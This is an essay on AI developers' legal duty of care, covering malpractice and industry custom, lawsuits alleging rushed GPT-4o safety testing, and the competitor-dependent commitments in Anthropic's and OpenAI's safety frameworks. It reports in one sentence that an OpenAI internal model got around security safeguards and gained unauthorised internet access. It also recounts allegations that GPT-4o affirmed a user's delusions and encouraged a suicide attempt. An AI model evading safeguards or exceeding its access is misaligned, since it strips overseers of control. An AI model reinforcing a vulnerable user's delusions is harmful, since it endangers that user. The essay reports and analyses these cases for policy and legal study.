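Two professional associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, both adopted a code of ethics for software engineers, as *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* reported in Communications of the ACM. Under the text published by the IEEE Computer Society, engineers may approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and that it passes appropriate tests. This is closer to a process standard than an outcome standard, because a well-founded belief can still be wrong. The clause does not specify which tests are appropriate or how much risk a safe product may carry.

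The code has little legal force by itself. A doctor needs a licence to practise and can lose it, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. Choi observes that professional ethics are legally binding only in specially designated professions such as medicine and law. Courts have long denied software developers that status, according to the abstract of *Software as a Profession* on beSpacific, a legal research site.

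Choi argued in that 2020 article that software developers meet the three conditions and should count as professionals. In *AI Malpractice*, he found the case for AI developers less clear. AI developers choose training methods and settings largely by trial and error, which is a reason to defer to custom. But they can hold back part of their data, test the trained model on it and estimate how well the model will handle new cases. Sampling is less informative for conventional software, where a fault may sit on any of an enormous number of paths through the code. If AI testing produces objective evidence of care, juries have less need to rely on custom.

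That contrast fits image classifiers better than models that write programs or plan a break-in. Choi accepts that open-ended outputs are harder to evaluate and that models often do worse in use than in tests. Of the other two conditions, he thought AI met the first, because harm was unavoidable even with competent work, but in early 2024 he doubted that it met the second, being an essential service. He compared AI to early aviation, when the law imposed strict liability for crashes because flying was dangerous and not yet common. He recommended strict liability for AI until it became part of ordinary life, and a fault standard after that. AI has spread quickly since then, so the comparison is already weaker. By September 2024, Choi argued that fault should be the starting point, and that customary care was arguably a better fit than a single standard of reasonableness because practices were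 still changing.

If courts accepted that view, a jury could not weigh the $50 million benefit of two more weeks of testing against the $20 million cost. It would have to ask whether competent developers normally ran the test. If none did, the defendant would probably win. The rule would also have some safety advantages, because developers would have to testify about what they and their colleagues actually do, and ethical principles that had become customary would gain the force of law. Choi notes that individual developers would probably need malpractice insurance, which does not yet exist for them. He thinks licensing could help keep out careless or malicious developers but is not essential, and he acknowledges the worry that a smaller workforce would disadvantage a country in global competition.

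Professional status could also change who can sue. Courts often reject ordinary negligence claims for purely financial losses, but Choi points out that this restriction does not apply to malpractice. That exception might help a robbed bank, but malpractice duties are usually owed to clients, and the bank may never have dealt with the developer. Sharma (2025) wants to make AI engineering a profession whose duties extend to third parties.

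Sharma also presents customary care as protection for engineers and professional status as a way to resist the dominance of large technology companies. An engineer under pressure to approve an untested model could refuse by citing a duty that also bound engineers at rival firms. This would reduce the commercial pressure to skip tests if the profession customarily ran them.

### Custom in a race

The case for relying on custom is strongest where outsiders understand the work poorly. A developer can find out what its competitors do before it releases a model, but it cannot know how a jury will estimate *P* several years later. Experts can also judge better than jurors whether a test is informative, and deferring to them leaves room for different approaches while the science is unsettled.

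If industry custom sets the duty of care, competition can lower it. Suppose every developer tests for four weeks, and one cuts this to two in order to release first. The others follow to avoid losing customers, and two weeks becomes the custom. Under the malpractice rule, the duty of care now requires only two weeks of testing, although the models are no safer. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff could still argue that the two missing weeks were worth their cost, and could use the industry's earlier practice to show that longer testing was feasible.

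Companies can also cause serious harm while following established practice. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a fault in their flight-control software, killing 346 people. According to Choi, Boeing argued that it had met the certification requirements, and a spokesman said the work followed accepted industry practices. Some of the most prominent AI researchers have called for development to slow down because they consider it too dangerous. Choi asks whether the law should let an occupation govern itself when many of its leaders believe that it cannot.

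In a competitive industry, it seems better to treat custom as evidence than as the standard. But a court can confidently override custom only if it can judge the precaution some other way. Even Hand, in the opinion that introduced his formula, left open whether custom should decide if a bargee had to be aboard at night. When experts cannot agree on the probability of harm (*P*), judges and juries will probably give more weight to what other developers do. For frontier models, this is most likely with the rarest and most severe harms, where competitive pressure on custom could do the most damage.

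### Safety frameworks as evidence of custom

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight, because courts can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Choi likewise expects compliance with a useful standard to be persuasive evidence of care, though not automatic proof. But sufficiently specific standards are hard to find. Choi criticises the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for leaving the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

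Developers' published safety frameworks are a more promising source, since they describe what particular companies intend to do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, sees industry standards emerging around risk analysis, third-party audits and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A court could probably find a custom of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. It would have more trouble finding a custom on how long to test or how much residual risk to accept, because each company decides these for itself and can change its mind.

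A published promise is weaker evidence of custom than actual conduct. If most developers promised four weeks of testing but carried out two, a defendant could argue that two weeks was the real custom. The plaintiff could reply that the industry considered four weeks prudent, as its promises showed. People suing OpenAI over its GPT-4o model have made shortened testing part of their case.

A framework can count against the company that wrote it, whatever its rivals do. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply *The T.J. Hooper* to AI and argue that when safety logs and risk assessments are available, developers have a duty to act on them regardless of custom. A developer that had listed network intrusion as a severe risk would struggle to claim that a bank robbery committed that way was unforeseeable. Its framework could also help a plaintiff suing a rival, by showing that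 a stricter precaution was practical.

This gives careful developers some power to raise the industry's standard, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" gives plaintiffs less evidence to use against it than one that promises two weeks of named tests. A safe harbour would reward specific procedures, but courts could then no longer fault a company for following outdated ones.

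## The GPT-4o lawsuits: shortened testing as evidence of fault

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. People who say the model harmed them or their relatives are suing the company, as are several American states. Many of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI cut the model's safety testing short to launch ahead of Google.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued in July 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, he alleges that GPT-4o spent weeks affirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged a suicide attempt in March 2025, which he survived. Florida had sued on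 behalf of the public a month before Lines did (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026).

### What the plaintiffs allege about the release

Lines alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, after rigorous testing. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present its competing Gemini model on 14 May. Altman allegedly moved the launch to 13 May, which left one week for safety testing. According to Tech Justice Law, GPT-4, an earlier model, had more than six months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them.

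The Florida Attorney General's Office gives much the same account. It adds that OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks before each release, later admitted that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The office also alleges that OpenAI's own safety framework required extensive evaluation by specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems. This requirement would support Florida's case only if GPT-4o counted as high-risk.

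No court has to accept these allegations yet. The plaintiffs rely heavily on press interviews with current and former employees, and Florida pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", which means it does not claim first-hand knowledge. Some of the quotations need checking. Lines attributes the words "reckless" and "recipe for disaster" to a GPT-4o tester, but his source is a Financial Times article from April 2025, eleven months after the model's launch, so a court would want to know which model the tester meant.

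Repetition across the lawsuits adds little evidence, because lawyers reuse text from one complaint to another. One paragraph of Michael Lines's complaint refers to "Sam's death", although Lines is alive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in eight suits that other states filed in October 2026.

### OpenAI's answer

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Government quotes OpenAI as saying that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

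Altman had defended the company's general approach in a public interview that April, arguing that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them gradually "while the stakes are relatively low". The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes this as evidence of carelessness, but the argument is reasonable, since millions of users will find faults that no test team would. Its weakness is that some of those users are hurt before the faults are found.

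OpenAI has made more detailed legal arguments in separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. That defence would be harder to use against Lines, who told the chatbot about his diagnosis and his delusions. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. If the California courts agreed, Lines and the Raines would lose their strict product liability claims and have to rely mainly on negligence.

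### What each claim requires

The negligence claims deal most directly with the developer's process. Lines must prove that OpenAI breached a duty of care it owed him and that the breach was a substantial factor in his injuries. He argues that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o comprehensively before selling it and made it end conversations about suicide. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, Google's timetable would be a poor defence. Florida also claims gross negligence, based on conscious disregard for safety. The allegation that Altman overruled his staff matters most to that claim. Lines sues Altman personally, arguing that Altman became responsible for doing the safety work carefully when he took charge of it.

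Lines also alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Under California law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, but one of the two statutes he cites took effect in January 2026, about nine months after his suicide attempt.

A defective design claim concerns the product itself. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The length of testing is in principle irrelevant to both questions, because a model could be defective or sound however long it was tested. Tech Justice Law argues that a safer design was available, since OpenAI's systems already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could similarly have ended conversations about self-harm. Florida's list of alternative designs includes listening to the scientists who recommended safety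 testing. That stretches the idea of a design, because testing is something a company does to a product, not a feature of it.

Failure to warn is also a strict liability claim, but it depends partly on what the developer could have known. Under California law, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" with the science of the time. A developer that never ran a test can therefore still be liable if the test was available then and would have revealed the danger. Lines must also show that a warning would have made a difference. He argues that he would have used ChatGPT less, or that his family and friends would have watched his use of it. The second seems more plausible for someone in a manic episode.

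Florida's consumer-protection claims rely most directly on the shortened testing. Under state law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". To win on that point, Florida would have to show that OpenAI conveyed this message and that it was misleading, but not that longer testing would have saved anyone. Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 users, for example, the maximum would be $1 billion.

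A company that promises nothing about testing could avoid a deception claim, but Florida also bans unfair practices. These include practices that cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Florida lists selling a dangerous product without adequate testing as one such practice, regardless of what the company promised.

For its nuisance claim, Florida must show that OpenAI's unreasonable conduct damaged public health or another right the public shares. It alleges suicides, violence, addiction and declining mental abilities across the state. A record of rushed testing could help show that the conduct was unreasonable, but it would not show how many people were harmed.

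### Testing records as evidence

If an OpenAI report from the week before the launch shows that testers posed as suicidal users in long conversations with the model and found few bad answers, it would be evidence of care. If they found many and OpenAI released the model unchanged, the report would show that OpenAI knew of the danger, and might support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. If OpenAI's files contain no such test, Lines can argue that a reasonable developer would have run one.

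OpenAI's published research has already become evidence in this way. In October 2025, the company disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. (Tech Justice Law gives the first figure as 800,000, which does not match its own numbers.) The disclosure came seven months after Lines's suicide attempt, so it is better evidence of the scale of the problem than of what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o. About a week before the attempt, OpenAI published research linking emotional use of ChatGPT to loneliness, but this was still ten months after the launch.

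Lines also cites an OpenAI evaluation in which later models gave the desired response in 27% of challenging mental health conversations. He infers that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical mental health conversations. But the evaluation tested different models on deliberately difficult cases, so it doesn't measure GPT-4o's failure rate in ordinary use.

### Whether lawsuits encourage testing

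Testing for problems can cost a developer less than not testing, though a developer might conclude that it is safer not to look. In a hypothetical case, a new model has a 30% chance of containing a dangerous fault. If the developer releases the model with the fault, the developer has a 50% chance of losing lawsuits worth $200 million. Skipping the test therefore costs $30 million on average. The test costs $5 million and would reveal any fault, and a repair would delay the release and lose $20 million in sales. Testing and repairing any fault costs $11 million on average, so the developer should test.

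If a rival were moving fast, the same delay might lose $120 million in sales. Testing and repairing would then cost $41 million on average, and skipping the test would be cheaper. But if juries treated a missing test as strong evidence of carelessness, raising the chance of losing to 80%, skipping it would cost $48 million and testing would again be cheaper. The worst choice would be to test, find the fault and release the model anyway, because the plaintiffs would have the warning in writing.

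The effect of these lawsuits on testing therefore depends on what courts infer from missing test records. If courts excuse developers for not knowing about risks they didn't test for, competition gives developers more reason to skip tests. Defective design claims reduce this problem because the plaintiff doesn't need to prove what the developer knew.

Keeping thinner records of the same tests would probably protect a developer less than it hoped. Lines and Florida based their accounts of the GPT-4o launch largely on employees' statements to journalists, and Lines also drew on testimony in another lawsuit. A developer with no written results would still face such evidence and, if its testing had been good, would have less to rebut it with. Publishing less is more tempting. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on how often people in crisis use ChatGPT were useful to the public, and nine months later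 they appeared in a complaint against the company.

### Whether full testing would have prevented the harm

Even if OpenAI cut testing to a week, Lines still has to connect the missing weeks of testing to his injuries. Launch plans, emails and staff testimony could show that the company shortened its tests, but not what longer testing would have found.

Some evidence suggests that longer testing would have helped. Tech Justice Law cites someone who helped test GPT-4 and said that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only after two months. OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. Testers with several months would have had more opportunity to notice this.

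The content of the tests is at least as important to Lines's case as their length. The team that called its work "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and six more months of testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon might have revealed nothing about its effect on a man having religious delusions.

The model also changed after its launch. Lines alleges that OpenAI added a memory feature in September 2024, which let GPT-4o draw on earlier conversations, and that updates in November and January made its answers more personal and emotional. He says these changes deepened his dependence. Testers in May 2024 could not have examined them. If the later changes caused the harm, how OpenAI tested each update matters more than its race with Google in May 2024.

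Lines would also have to show that OpenAI would have acted on a bad result, and that the fix would have prevented his suicide attempt. Suppose there was a 60% chance that full testing would have revealed the problem, a 70% chance that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and an 80% chance that the fix would have prevented the attempt. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about 34%.

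The design claim avoids most of this chain. Lines would have to prove that the model's design was a substantial factor in his injuries, but not that any test would have revealed the defect. OpenAI could still point to other causes, such as his bipolar disorder and a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, before the worst of the conversations. Lines replies that he had managed his illness until then and had never had suicidal thoughts. California law also bars developers such as OpenAI from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

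The shortened testing is strong evidence of how OpenAI may have behaved but weaker evidence of why Lines was injured. Plaintiffs will probably use it to persuade juries that the company deserves punishment, and rely on the design claims to establish liability.

### The cases in late 2026

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve California cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs survived. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion, including Raine, involve wrongful death claims. Four more people sued in San Francisco in October, and their lawyers expect these cases to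 join the coordinated group, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, as *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reported in July. In September, the federal court sent it back to state court because it lacked jurisdiction over the state's claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The rulings in California and Florida settled where and how the cases would proceed, but did not decide whether one week of testing was negligent.

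The eight states that sued on 14 October also allege insufficient testing and false claims of safety. Counting Florida, courts in nine states have similar claims before them and could reach different conclusions about the same release. Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Some plaintiffs want the courts to control future testing as well as award money. Lines asks for quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September Florida requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Either order would impose a process standard on OpenAI alone, leaving Google and other rivals free to set their own testing schedules.

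## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite: commitments that depend on competitors

A court order against one developer does not bind its rivals, and neither does a company's voluntary commitment. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, and to pause if it could not. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first real test of the new commitments came less than nine months later, when Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

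### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic applied this outcome standard by specifying the safeguards that dangerous abilities would require. For example, before deploying a model that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to show that criminal groups and most other attackers would struggle to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold for a dangerous ability, it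 had to treat the model as having crossed it.

If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the company met the security standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

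The promise was less absolute than it looked, because Anthropic never quantified "acceptable". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic now says the old commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, which is true of the main text but not of the footnote.

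Anthropic's compliance record shows that it was easier to check whether a test was late than whether a risk was unacceptable. In October 2024, the company reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. By 10 February 2026, the company was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research, and was relying on more subjective judgements than it wanted. It published the policy rewrite two weeks later.

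### What remained unconditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February and has amended it several times since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

The difference is clearest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but says it "cannot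 commit" to unilaterally achieving the level of safety it recommends for all developers.

Anthropic weakened its commitments less for other dangers. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. The weaker commitments matter most for more advanced systems, where safeguards are harder to build and the company might lose its lead if it delays.

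Most of the unconditional duties concern publication and review. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report describing its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic must say so, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies heavily on this comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must also analyse their safeguards and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must then approve the report.

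Some of these duties are loose. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are "not hard commitments". It must keep to the safeguards described in its risk reports or report that it has changed them. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers see an almost complete version and publish their criticisms, which can cover the company's reasoning as well as its procedures. This can embarrass the company, but reviewers have no power to stop a release, and they normally receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it.

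About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a phrase carried over from the 2025 version. That limit mattered less in 2025 because the procedures then included a rule for stopping. A reviewer can now confirm that a risk report came out on time and that at least 200 employees saw the full text. Anthropic could pass the review while its models posed a high risk, provided it had reported the risk properly.

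### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of its three scenarios involve a highly capable model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
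| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

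Evidence of a lead is hard to get because it concerns models that rivals have not released and may not have mentioned. Strong evidence of safety is even harder to get, because Anthropic needs it for every competitor near the threshold. With four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting good evidence about each, the chance of getting it about all four would be 41%. A single secretive company could prevent the commitment from applying. Anthropic could more easily establish that one rival has a better safeguard, especially if the rival publishes it, but the promise is weakest in that scenario.

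Appendix A contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. It also contains no promise to delay when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use judgement. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it amended the policy in April to make clear that it remains free to do so, a useful freedom that every developer already has.

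Even the promise to delay while in the lead is limited, because delaying uses up the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed five months to make its models safe, the policy would stop requiring the delay after three months at most, before the work was finished, though the company could choose to keep waiting.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that the new policy lets Anthropic release a model without passing any fixed safety test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that the company commits to safety only when it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". He also writes that if Anthropic tried and failed to match its competitors' safeguards, it would not delay. This is a fair description of general upleveling, but where all its close competitors have strong safety measures, the current text does commit Anthropic to delay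 until it has matched them.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic defends the rewrite on the premise that society should care about the total risk from AI, not the risk from one company. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has also argued that a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in different countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

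This argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. If a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3, a pause by the careful developer lowers the total from 4 points to 3, provided the rival carries on as before. The pause makes the world less safe only if it increases the rival's contribution by more than 1 point. That could happen if the rival took over the careful developer's customers and used the money to move faster, or if the careful developer would otherwise have discovered safeguards that the rival would adopt. Both are plausible, but they depend on the length of the pause, since a developer would lose much less influence in six weeks than in two years.

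Any developer can also use the same reasoning. If five companies each add 1 point to the risk, each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the other four. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies, probably under national laws, to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Until outside bodies do this, Anthropic decides under its own policy when competition excuses it.

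Critics can reply that a promise dropped when keeping it would hurt the company was never a constraint. A promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue, which in a competitive industry is usually when rivals are close. Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023. It conceded in the new policy that the dangerous situation it described, in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it could be tested. The replacement is also easy to change. Anthropic produced nine versions of the policy in less than three years, and its board can approve another after consulting the trust.

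The criticism seems too strong as a description of the whole policy. To meet its earlier standards, Anthropic built filters against weapons-related requests and tightened its security, and it has promised to maintain both. The company regards forcing such work as one of the policy's successes. The old promise therefore seems to have affected Anthropic's behaviour when keeping it mainly required engineering work and some inconvenience to users. But the rewrite is good evidence that Anthropic would not have kept the promise if doing so had meant losing the lead to a rival.

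Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Under general upleveling, Anthropic commits to respond similarly when a rival does something better.

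Amodei accepts that the method works best for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this trade is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. Recruitment is probably better at spreading practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing risk reports. A rival is unlikely to give up months of sales just to attract better applicants.

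### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI dealt with the same problem in April 2025, when it updated its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
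3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is close to the footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but the two companies attached different conditions. Anthropic's footnote did not require the company to stay safer than the careless rival, and it could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold. But it did require Anthropic to argue to the government for regulation.

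OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's Appendix A have opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements apply until it confirms that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are being careful. A developer that knows little about its competitors would have to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but Appendix A would not require it to delay. Since developers usually know little about each other's unreleased models, this difference may matter more than the detailed conditions.

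OpenAI's clause could still lower standards across an industry. If the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, other companies can easily remain more protective than it is. Several companies with the same clause could each reduce their safeguards to just above that developer's, which is close to the result Anthropic fears from a lone pause. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would judge its own compliance. A developer could reasonably find that its own adjustment added little risk, even if all the companies' adjustments together added a lot.

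The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is probably the most useful of the four conditions. Regulators and customers would learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements and could challenge its account of the rival. Other developers would also have a reason to reconsider their own safeguards, which they might then strengthen or weaken.

### The threshold announcement of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes a substantial part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubled pace means two years' normal progress in one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, a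 doubled pace would produce an 81-fold improvement (nine times nine).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the disclosure was about where the company's research was heading.

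Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because test results show faster progress only after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the company did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The evaluator METR, which had seen confidential data, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

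The announcement triggered the measures that Anthropic had promised for this threshold regardless of what its rivals did. Some were already under way, including its ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it also met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to attack its filters against biological weapons and compared the results with those of outsiders paid to find flaws.

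It is much less clear that the announcement triggered anything in Appendix A. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Both promises to delay apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic did not consider its newest model to be one. If it expected to develop one imminently, it would have to establish either that it had a clear lead or that all its close competitors were safe.

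*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A competitor with models that capable may well be close to the threshold, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach it. The incident also makes it harder to find strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk. OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but Anthropic would need to know that it had. General upleveling does not depend on the threshold. On this evidence, the announcement probably triggered neither promise to delay.

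The 2025 policy would have treated a similar finding more strictly. It set a threshold for models able to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing them. Anthropic also had to specify the full safeguards before training a model that reached the threshold. The comparison is inexact because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the overall pace of research can meet the new one. The footnote might also have let the company lower the requirement. But the 2025 policy required the safeguards first by default, whereas the 2026 policy recommends that the industry have security against state-level attackers.

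### The delay that the policy did not require

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. According to Lotz, Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one.

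A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow frontier development on its own. The delay is evidence against that conclusion, and it weakens the broadest version of the argument against pausing unilaterally, since Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage without a matching promise from its rivals. OpenAI had done the same in September, although only after a model had evaded its safeguards. Neither case shows that a developer would pause for a year, or continue a pause while a careless rival overtook it.

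The delay also gave competitors little assurance, because it was voluntary. A competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and Anthropic can shorten or skip its next delay without breaking the policy. If Appendix A had clearly required the delay, competitors would have known under what conditions to expect another, though the board could still have changed those conditions.

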